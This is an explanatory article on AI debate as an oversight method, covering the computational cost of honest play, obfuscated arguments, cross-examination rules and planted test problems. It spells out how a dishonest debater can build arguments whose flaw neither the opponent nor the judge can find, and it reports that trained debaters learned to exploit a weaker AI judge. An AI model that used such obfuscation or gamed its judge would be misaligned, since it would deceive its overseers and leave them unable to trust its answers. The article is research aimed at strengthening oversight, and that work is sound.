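# The Extra Computational Cost of Honest Play in AI Debate

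## How debate oversight works and where computation is spent

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge with less knowledge or computing power decides which one won. The verdict serves as a training reward, which is meant to teach a system to give answers it can defend against a capable opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since developed much of the theory.

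A judge can rely on a debate's verdict only if the honest debater can win, and winning takes computation. If arguing honestly takes much more computation than arguing dishonestly, then when both debaters have the same amount, the dishonest one has an advantage and may win.

### A debate about a code change

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the method with an AI that writes a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program). Having an expert read every pull request during training would be slow and expensive, so a second AI reviews the code. Suppose the reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder responds by tracing the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library (ready-made code from elsewhere),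 and claims that the library behaves differently from what the coder said. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The exchange can stop here because a human judge who has not read the pull request can look up which version is running, and that fact decides the debate.

Both debaters see the question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. A debater that drops its line of argument for a new one has conceded, so a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments and counterarguments and stays short even when the full set is enormous.

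The honest debater is the one that argues for the correct answer and follows the protocol truthfully. In the example, this is the reviewer if the production version differs and the coder if it does not. Nobody outside the debate knows in advance which debater is honest, so a protocol has to make honesty computationally feasible in both roles.

To prove results about such a game, theorists replace the person with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question per query in a single step. In practice, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a debater that queries the oracle is using what it learned in training to predict how a human would answer. When the judge queries it, a real person has to answer, so only the judge's queries take human time. The theory also needs a transcript, a step-by-step record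 of a computation or argument that someone can check at each step. The coder's trace of the function is a transcript, and for a language model following written instructions, the transcript is the text it produces.

In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, one subclaim becomes the new topic, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left. Suppose one debater, the coder, defends a change to a shop's refund system against another, the reviewer. The coder splits "the change is correct" into three subclaims: the new function returns the right amounts, the rest of the shop's software still works with it, and the refunds reach the accounts. The reviewer disputes the amounts, so the coder splits that subclaim into three more, about reading the order, converting the currency and rounding the result. The reviewer disputes the currency conversion, and the judge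 checks it. This tree has width 3, the number of subclaims per split, and depth 2, the number of successive splits. If the coder had split every subclaim, the bottom row would hold 3 × 3 = 9 claims, called leaves, and the judge would have checked one of them. A tree of width q and depth d has about q^d leaves, so a tree of width 10 and depth 6 has about a million, but the debate passes through only six splits.

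Two properties make a protocol trustworthy. Completeness means that an honest debater can defend a correct claim, and soundness means that an honest debater can defeat an incorrect one. For the refund system, completeness protects good code from a reviewer that invents faults, while soundness keeps bad code from passing. In the doubly-efficient paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both properties in terms of probability, requiring the judge to accept a correct claim more than half the time and an incorrect one less than half the time, whatever the dishonest side does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the remaining error. Their definition also limits the honest debater's running time, which the original theory did not.

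### The PSPACE result and its unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI supplies a solution and the judge merely checks it, the pair can settle the larger class NP. Now let Alice make a statement x and Bob reply with y. Alice can force a win exactly when

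∃x ∀y H(question, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and with it the power to settle harder problems. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The 2018 theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

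The example of counting primes shows how debate divides the work between the debaters and the judge. The question is how many primes lie below 2^100. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred halvings, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction.

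The debaters have done far more computation. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^50 steps for this range, or about a quadrillion. An honest Alice must do this computation to find the total, and may have to repeat it dozens of times for the midpoints as the range shrinks. A dishonest Bob who wants to dispute a true total can pick halves at random. If Alice lies carelessly, she has probably miscounted both halves, so an honest Bob can pick either. But if she keeps one half exact and puts the whole error into the other, Bob needs his own count to be certain of picking the half with the error. None of this work appears in the theorem, because it assumes that both debaters have "arbitrary computational power".

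The 2018 paper's case for debate rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For debaters with unlimited computation, the claim requires little, since the honest side will find any refutation that exists. For real systems, it depends on how much computation it takes to lie and how much to refute the lie, so it can be true of one problem and false of another. Irving and colleagues call it an empirical matter in any particular setting, and describe the link to PSPACE as an analogy, since they do not expect trainable systems to solve all such problems. They also note that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, which training a model against a copy of itself would ensure. However, equal strength does not help when the honest side needs to do more computation than the dishonest side.

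### Five different costs

Discussions of whether debate is "efficient" often run together several kinds of work, done by different parties at different times.

Any system would have to find the right answer, even without a debate. For the coder, that means writing a refund function that works. Irving and colleagues worried that a model might need more capacity to debate than just to know the answer. They thought the gap might be small in practice, partly because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway.

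Writing an argument for an answer can take far more computation than finding the answer. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. It reaches the answer in a few steps that a person could not judge, and a version that a person could judge might be as long as the training data. They accept on general grounds that the human-readable version is at most polynomially longer, but if its length grows as the square, a million steps become a trillion. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this extra computation by developing only the disputed branch. In the recursive protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an honest first debater splits a claim d times and answers q subclaims after each split. Its time is therefore proportional to d × (T_D + q × T),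 where T_D is the time for one split and T is the time to answer one subclaim. For a tree of width 10 and depth 6, the debater answers 60 subclaims, while the full tree has a million leaves. This keeps computation low only if T is small, so the debater must be able to answer a high-level subclaim without working through everything below it.

The opposing debater has the separate job of finding the flaw in a false argument. A reviewer who runs the refund code and sees a wrong amount knows that some leaf of the coder's tree is false, but does not yet know which. Li and colleagues point out that identifying the false subclaim may be much harder than producing the subclaims was. This difference would matter for debaters with limited computation, but not for two debaters able to solve anything in PSPACE. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based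 on debate* (2025) describes as a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

The most encouraging results concern the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read from the question and the debate together. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and they put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. The method gives the judge's work to the debaters. One debater writes out every elementary step of the procedure the judge would have followed, the other points to a step that is allegedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a procedure of m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits. Twenty is roughly log₂ of a million, and a procedure of a trillion steps would raise the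 bound to only about 43. But a debater still has to write out all m steps, doing the work the judge avoids, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computation. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic bound holds when their computation is limited.

Training a model to do any of this takes further computation, and the model may not learn a winning strategy even if one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters that do not know in advance how the judge decides and must learn it from verdicts, one question at a time. They construct cases in which debaters playing against each other never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. In some of their cases, a learner makes at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force it to make on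 the order of m × k. In early training experiments by Wells and colleagues, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

How often debates are run depends on the design. Irving and colleagues would run them only in training, after which the model answers without debate. In the doubly-efficient proposal, debates also run when the model is in use, so every answer requires the debaters' computation. These debates have no human judges, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

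### The overhead of honest play

The overhead of honest play is the computation the honest side needs to win, divided by a stated baseline. The literature uses two baselines. The doubly-efficient paper compares the honest debater's effort with the computation needed to solve the problem. The prover-estimator paper compares one debater's effort with its opponent's, and guarantees that the honest side can win with effort "comparable to their dishonest opponent". However, *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that this protocol still requires one debater to have more computation than the other by a certain factor, and calls for protocols that need a smaller advantage.

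The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 units of computation to solve and can be debated under two hypothetical protocols.

| | Honest side's cost | Liar's cost | Overhead against solving | Overhead against opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 100 |
| Protocol B | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50 | 1.25 |

Under protocol A, honest play takes only twice as much computation as the task itself. But a dishonest debater needs just 20 units, so if both debaters have the same budget, any budget from 20 up to 2,000 units lets the dishonest one make its case while the honest one runs out before it can answer. Under protocol B, this happens only with budgets from 40,000 to 50,000 units, so a modest increase in budget prevents it. However, protocol B requires fifty times as much computation as the task, which a developer could avoid by not using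 debate at all. Irving and colleagues raised this second problem when they warned that people are less likely to adopt debate if it makes systems weaker than those trained in other ways.

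## Why refuting a false claim can cost more than making it

A short refutation can be very hard to find. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that cryptographers set as a public challenge. The claim that no number between 1 and 10^135 divides it is false, and a single divisor in that range is enough to prove this. Weis (2026) factored the number with the AI model Claude and published two such divisors, each 135 digits long, in *RSA-896*. A computer can check them with a single multiplication in far less than a second. Finding them was hard, even though a fast test could already show that they existed.

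### Who has to search

An existence claim is a claim that some object has a certain property, and a universal claim here is a claim that no object does. We assume that debaters must name any object they rely on.

| Claim | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Some number in this range divides x" | The claimant must find a divisor, and the opponent only checks it | The opponent only checks whatever number the claimant offers |
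| "No number in this range divides x" | The claimant only checks whatever number the opponent offers | The opponent must find a divisor, and the claimant only checks it |

Only the honest side has to find an object that proves its case, because whenever a liar would need one, none exists. In the other two cases the honest side needs little computation, since it can refute a false divisor with one division.

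The rule works badly when the honest side has good reason to believe that an object exists but has not found it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a debate about whether any string of zeros and ones satisfies some condition. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist. The dishonest debater divides the possible strings into two groups and says that neither group contains one. If neither debater knows such a string, the honest one cannot tell which group to dispute.

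A popular saying, often called Brandolini's law, is that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. The saying began as a remark on social media, and the figure isn't based on any measurement. It also doesn't distinguish between finding an error, explaining it and getting people to listen. People probably remember the nonsense that took them an afternoon to refute better than the false claims they dismissed at a glance. If the factor were always ten, a developer could compensate by giving both debaters ten times the computation that a lie takes. In the primality example, however, the factor grows with the size of the problem.

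### The primality example

The standard example comes from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later generalized it. The question is whether a large number x is prime, when x is in fact the product of two large primes that nobody has disclosed.

The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite, meaning not prime, without finding a factor. It refines a simpler check, which uses the fact that if an odd number p is prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For example, 2^76 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, so 77 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 11. Miller–Rabin also catches some composite numbers that pass the simpler check, and it stays fast for numbers hundreds of digits long.

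The liar claims that x is prime. Any composite number has a divisor no larger than its square root, so the liar splits the numbers from 2 to √x into q intervals and denies, for each one, that it contains a divisor of x. The opponent picks an interval to dispute, the liar splits it into q smaller ones, and they repeat this until a single number remains for the judge to check. Since x has exactly one prime factor below √x, exactly one of the first q denials is false. The liar sizes the intervals so that the factor seems equally likely to be in each.

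This is a clear example of an obfuscated argument. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that one denial is false, but neither knows which. An opponent that could reliably pick the interval containing the factor could follow the splits down to that factor, and so could factor x. The liar only has to write down the endpoints of some intervals.

An opponent that chooses at random has a 1/q chance of picking the right interval at each split. After d splits its chance of reaching the one false leaf is

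(1/q)^d = q^−d.

If the debaters repeat the debate N times with fresh random choices, the chance of reaching the false leaf at least once is 1 − (1 − q^−d)^N. For large trees, a 95% chance of reaching it requires about 3q^d debates.

| Width q | Depth d | Chance in one debate | Debates for a 50% chance | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 | 6 | 26 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
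| 10 | 6 | 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

Taking the majority verdict would not help here, because the liar wins nearly every debate. The rules would have to let one exposed falsehood outweigh all the liar's wins. Even then, reading all million leaves of the largest tree would take fewer checks than the three million random debates.

For RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, narrowing the candidates to one takes around 300 tenfold splits, so random choices succeed with a probability of about 10^−300. An honest debater would do better to factor the number with the best known algorithm, but that is also infeasible. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimated on 1 December 2026 that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, the current record.

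No one has proved that factoring must be hard, and its cost has been falling. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. A fast factoring algorithm would let the honest debater win this debate.

Barnes and Christiano also show how a liar can defend any false statement F in formal logic, without number theory. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false: the second if A is true, the first if A is false. If the opponent disputes "A", the liar picks another such statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If the opponent disputes "A implies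 F", the liar splits it in the same way. Each level of splitting doubles the number of leaves in the full tree, and exactly one leaf is still false. After 20 levels the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, but the liar has had to think of only 20 statements, one for each split on the path the debate took.

The honest debater's odds improve when an argument has more flaws. In a counting problem like the one about primes below 2^100, a liar might overstate the total by 8 and spread the excess as evenly as possible over the halves, the quarters, and so on. Barnes and colleagues treat this as an argument with about 8 errors, where each random choice of a half leaves half of the remaining errors in the part still being debated. After 20 halvings, the honest debater's chance of ending on an error is about 8/2^20, or 1 in 131,072. A liar therefore does best with a small error in an argument that can be split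 many times.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in experiments with human debaters. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI had pairs of people debate questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. The debaters understood the physics and stood in for capable AI systems. One defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. In one question, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

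The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore moved to a recursive format. In each round, both sides made two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording, which the team countered with cross-examination.

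Long arguments remained a problem. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. The honest case was that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and so squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step failed, even though playing both sides meant the honest debater knew everything the dishonest one knew.

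The team then built such arguments on purpose, and found that they could do so for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that the answer follows from it, and repeats the process for whichever assertion the opponent attacks. In the resulting trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, nothing in the early splits indicated which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to look at every node.

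The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of errors and the other says probably has an error somewhere. An honest debater attacking an obfuscated argument says the same thing as a dishonest debater attacking a sound one. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell these cases apart. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks ten, the judge finds no error 99% of the time, and the judge would also find none in a sound argument.

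The honest arguments were also long and complex. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to ask. The team had started screening judges and accepted only those who answered all five of its critical-reasoning questions correctly, so careless judging does not explain the difficulty.

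These experiments produced worked examples of obfuscation but did not measure how often it fools judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, the answer was "Not systematically". Because the problem arose unprompted, Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that training may push AI debaters towards obfuscation as well. That is plausible because the tactic wins, but the dishonest debaters in these experiments were people assigned to defend a wrong answer by any means they could find.

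### Proposed ways out

Banning the kinds of argument that lend themselves to obfuscation might work in the primality debate. An honest debater could persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of x, so failing to find a mistake counts in the proof's favour. For this reason Barnes and Christiano did not expect the primality example to defeat debate, but they saw no such difference in the physics arguments. A ban on long arguments in which every step must hold would also exclude many honest arguments. A rule that debaters must argue the way they actually reasoned would fail because an honest expert often relies on intuition and has to construct a different argument for a layperson.

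The debaters could instead hold a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. An expert may well sense that it is, but perhaps only because similar problems have gone more smoothly when approached another way. That kind of experience is hard to break into steps a judge can check.

Another reader suggested that both sides write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down. With this method, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the judge may also use random numbers. The hope had been to reach everything in PSPACE.

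*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to catch a lying debater. The opponent multiplies two primes of its choosing and asks a copy of the liar that has not seen the debate about the product's factors. Because the opponent knows the factors, it can expose a debater that only pretends to be able to answer such questions. This works only if the opponent can make up problems that look just like the real one and whose solutions it knows. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, making up a solved example is as hard as solving a given one. The copy could also answer "I don't know", which would count against the liar only if the two problems were similar enough in difficulty. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to define this similarity usefully.

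Giving the opponent more computation may be enough in less extreme cases. In the discussion of the same post, one participant pointed out that when the task is to find the best option, an opponent that works longer can often expose a poor answer by finding a better one. Factoring offers no such partial progress. According to another comment, a liar has to spread its error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere. Nobody knows yet how common the hard cases are. Prover-estimator debate instead lets the opponent state how likely each subclaim is to be true, so it does not have to locate the flaw.

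### Bad assets in financial products

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010) gives an independent example from economics. A seller bundles loans into securities and knows which classes of loans are bad. The buyer knows roughly how many bad classes to expect but not which ones.

In the simplest version, each security draws on a pool of loans and pays a fixed sum unless too many of them default. If the seller distributes the loans at random, the bad ones spread out evenly and do little damage. A dishonest seller picks some of the securities and puts extra bad loans into them. The number needed is only about the square root of the pool's size, so in a pool of 10,000 loans, about 100 extra bad ones make the security much more likely to default. This takes the seller almost no extra work, since it has to assign the loans anyway.

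To detect the trick, the buyer must find a group of securities that draw on the same group of loan classes more often than chance would explain. Computer scientists call this the hidden dense subgraph problem. A buyer with unlimited computation could try every possible group of classes, but real buyers have limited computation. Arora and colleagues assume in the 2012 version of their paper that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a rigged arrangement from a random one when the numbers of loans and securities lie in certain ranges.

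The paper's formulas, without constant factors, can be applied to a market with 100,000 loan classes and 10,000 securities of 10,000 loans each. If the bad loans would cost a buyer $1 million without bundling, random bundling reduces the loss to about $100,000, and rigged bundling raises it to about $3.2 million. A buyer who cannot tell the two apart has to allow for the larger loss. An honest seller has no simple way to prove that it did not rig the bundles, just as an honest debater may be unable to prove that a long argument contains no flaw.

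All of this depends on the hardness assumption, which a commentary in Communications of the ACM cautioned might be false. The paper presents a mathematical model and does not show that any seller has done this. *Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) proves that the effect disappears if market rules require sellers to build their securities in a certain form.

Unlike the liar in the primality debate, the seller knows where the trap is. Anyone with the seller's list of bad classes could find the trap at once by counting the bad loans in each security.

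### When the flaw is easy to find

The same is true of debaters that are copies of one model. If the liar knows which of its steps is false, the honest copy normally knows too and can challenge that step directly, so obfuscation protects the liar only when the liar does not know where its own error is.

The flaw is also easy to find in a short argument whose errors are local, meaning that each step is right or wrong on its own. Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, consider a proof with 2^n lines, far too long to write out, and a small circuit that produces any line on request. Two of the lines contradict each other, so the proof must contain an error. Anyone can check a given line quickly, but finding an error is in general at least as hard as factoring. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) points out that if the whole proof is written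 out, a computer can find the bad step in time polynomial in the proof's length by checking every line. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably today's models spot such errors.

A long argument can be safe too, if it takes many flaws to make its conclusion false. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If a debater says that two-thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counts as support don't support it. An opponent that picks one of those papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, however many papers there are. But if the debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one miscounted paper among the 50 is enough to make the claim false, and the opponent may have to check them all.

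## Questioning that makes lying more expensive

In some debates, lying takes more computation than honesty. Suppose the coder in the refund example knows that its function rounds some amounts wrongly and wants to hide the fault. When the reviewer asks what the function returns for a particular order, an honest coder would run it and report the result. The dishonest coder also has to run it, to find out what to hide. Then it has to invent a false amount that looks right, and make its later answers about tax, totals and account balances agree with that amount. After 20 answers, there are 190 pairs of answers that could contradict each other. An honest coder doesn't have to check any of them, because true answers to clear questions cannot conflict.

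### How long people take to lie

Psychologists have measured the extra effort people need to lie, mostly by timing short answers on a computer. In 2017, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, in *Lying Takes Time*, pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. A later article, *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, calls the difference large but notes that these studies left out lies people tell on their own initiative. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, pooled 21 studies with 792 participants and again found that telling the truth was faster.

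In this research, a large effect size can mean a short delay. In an experiment reported in *When deception becomes easy*, lies took 1,467 milliseconds on average and truths took 1,387, a difference of about 6%. The effect size was f = 0.62, where 0.4 counts as large. In ordinary speech, even the effect size is small. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a review of 41 studies in which liars paused 0.177 standard deviations longer before answering.

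Part of the delay in lying seems to come from choosing what to say. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) showed people a coloured square and had them name its colour or lie about it. The delay was longer when people could choose among several false colours than when only one was available. It was also longer when the experimenters told people to lie than when people decided for themselves, so studies of instructed lying may overstate the delay for people who choose to lie.

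These results don't carry over directly to trained models. The people in the colour experiments already knew the truth and had to suppress it, whereas a debater may not know which of its claims is false. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it writes, whether or not the statement is true, so lying takes longer only if the model writes more, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. Training that rewards a model for winning from either side does little to make the truth its default answer. A model can also reread everything it has said so far, so it doesn't have to remember a false story as a person does, though cross-examination removes this advantage.

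### How cross-examination works

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguous wording. For example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar supports this with two subclaims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. The liar can defend whichever subclaim the opponent disputes, by listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each list is right under some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice.

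The opponent could simply ask what "between" means. But a liar that already knows which subclaim is under attack can pick whichever meaning protects it, so the opponent has to put the question to a copy of the liar that doesn't know. Under the 2019 rules, this works as follows:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
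2. The system restores a copy of the debater that wrote the text, exactly as it was just after writing it. The copy has seen the debate up to that point and nothing later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The questioner can repeat the question around ten times and choose which answer to use.
4. The chosen question and answer go into the debate transcript, in place of an argument from the questioner.

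If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second subclaim is false, and the opponent disputes it. If the copy says that both ranges include 5, the opponent disputes the step from the two subclaims to the total. If the liar later uses a different meaning than its copy gave, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater loses if there is convincing evidence that it has done either. The rules award no points for a contradiction itself. A reader of the writeup considered making a debater lose automatically whenever its answer differed from its copy's, but saw that an opponent could then ask something so obscure that an honest debater and its copy would also disagree.

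Copying a language model is easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, one can delete the later messages from its context and ask again. The OpenAI team, which worked with human debaters, rewound the debate whenever a debater gave an answer their opponent hadn't expected. The team also designed a version in which a teammate waits outside the room and answers in the debater's place, but had not tested it.

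Another reader compared the liar's position to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions about it. A cheat can avoid choosing a word and give whichever answer rules out the fewest words. This takes more work than answering honestly, since the cheat has to check that some word still fits all its answers, but a fast computer can do it. This strategy fails if the questions go to separate copies of the cheat. A copy that hasn't heard the earlier answers can't adjust to them, so the cheat has to choose a word before the game starts.

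A debater can still try to avoid committing to an answer. If a copy replies that a question is badly framed, the opponent has nothing to contradict, but can quote the evasion if the debater later relies on the claim in question. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

They also suspected that the game has no stable outcome for training to settle on. A liar does better when its own copies can predict its answers and its opponent cannot, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate in secret and lose if they choose different moves.

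### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate cannot settle problems beyond PSPACE, however clever the debaters are. A computer can work out who wins with perfect play by trying every possible debate in turn, using only enough memory for one debate at a time. Cross-examination gets past this limit because the judge can use answers that the debaters would give but never write down.

Suppose a computation takes 2^n steps, its memory is too large for the judge to read at even a single step, and the liar claims a false final result. Without cross-examination, the liar briefly describes the memory at the start, the middle and the end, and the honest debater has to dispute one half. After two or more halvings, all three descriptions are vague. Many exact versions of the middle state may then fit the first half and many others the second, even if none fits both, so the liar can defend whichever half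 the honest debater disputes.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar, as it was at the start of the debate, for the value of any single bit of memory at any step. The copy has no access to later moves, so its usual answer to each question is fixed from the beginning. These answers form an enormous table describing the whole computation, and the table contains an error because the final result is false. The honest debater, which has unlimited computation, works out the whole table in advance and steers the n halvings towards the error.

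Eventually only one step is left, and it involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the liar states the bits as they appear in the table, the judge sees that the step breaks the rules of the computation. If the liar changes a bit, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit. In the simplest case of the proof, each copy gives the table's value more than half the time, so the probability that at least one of ten tries produces it is above 1 − 2^−10, or 99.9%.

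The table can also hold a proposed solution too long to write out, so debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a survey of alignment methods by complexity class, places this form of debate above several rival methods, which it puts in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

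Such rankings assume optimal play. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally, so a safety argument based on optimal play doesn't apply to the machines people do build. Another replied that knowing what happens under optimal play is still useful, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best policy given unlimited resources. That is a fair reason to prefer one protocol over another, but it doesn't help estimate how much computation honest play needs, since the honest debater in the proof does an exponential amount of work.

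### What the questions cost the honest side

Answering takes relatively little computation, because an honest debater gives a short reply to each question and doesn't have to prepare a story first. With ten repetitions, the debater gives ten short replies, and the judge reads only the one that the questioner selects.

The questioner has more to do, because it must predict what the liar's copies would say about both halves of an argument to know which half to dispute. Barnes and colleagues assume that it can, because the debaters are copies of each other and so each knows what the other knows. A reader objected that two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would learn little about each other's. One suggested remedy was for both debaters to share a single model's internal computations, so that whatever one works out is available to the other. The person who suggested this said they were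 fairly uncertain about such details.

For computations short enough to carry out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that an honest debater in either role needs time proportional to T log T, where T is the number of steps needed to solve the problem. The debater runs the computation once and keeps track of its place. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. Cross-examination leaves the bound on the debaters' time unchanged but reduces the judge's time, which no longer grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. However, the first debater has to write out the entire computation, which recursive debate was meant to avoid.

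### Liars that stay consistent

Even after a liar commits to a complete argument, the honest debater must find the flaw in it, which is infeasible if the argument is obfuscated. In the primality debate, every copy of the liar denies that any interval contains a divisor of x, so the honest debater can't find the false denial by asking again.

The honest debater could ask the liar where the proof of the Miller–Rabin test goes wrong. The liar can reply that some step must be wrong but that it doesn't know which, without contradicting anything else it has said. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that their rules, even with cross-examination, do not solve the obfuscation problem. With polynomial-time debaters, the guarantee drops from NEXP to MA.

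The liar in this debate avoids both kinds of extra work the dishonest coder had to do. It has no known fault to hide, and it can answer every question about the intervals with the same word.

### Planting problems with known answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes using made-up problems to test whether a liar can do what its argument implies it can. A debater that says an interval contains no divisor of x is claiming it can answer questions of this kind. The challenger therefore makes up a similar question, whose answer it already knows, and asks a fresh copy of the debater. If the copy gives an answer, the challenger may make that question the new topic, and it wins if the answer is false. If the copy says "I don't know", the challenger has to go back to disputing a step of the original argument.

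Such questions are easy to make up for factoring. To match a 617-digit x, the challenger needs two secret primes of about 309 digits. Roughly one odd number in 350 of that size is prime, so a few hundred runs of the Miller–Rabin test are usually enough to find each one. The challenger multiplies the primes and asks whether the product has a divisor in an interval chosen to contain the smaller prime. A copy that always answers "no" is wrong, and the judge can confirm this with one division. The challenger also mixes in intervals without a divisor, to catch a copy that always answers "yes". A copy that guesses would get ten such questions right about once in a thousand attempts. The challenger can do all this without ever learning where the divisor of x lies.

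The method fails for proof of work, the problem on which Bitcoin mining is based. The task is to find a number that, combined with a given text, produces a hash that meets a fixed condition, such as starting with 80 zero bits. Hashes look random, so each attempt to get 80 zero bits succeeds with probability 2^−80, and a solution takes about 10^24 attempts on average. To plant a solved example, a challenger needs a text and a number that work together, and finding any such pair takes just as many attempts.

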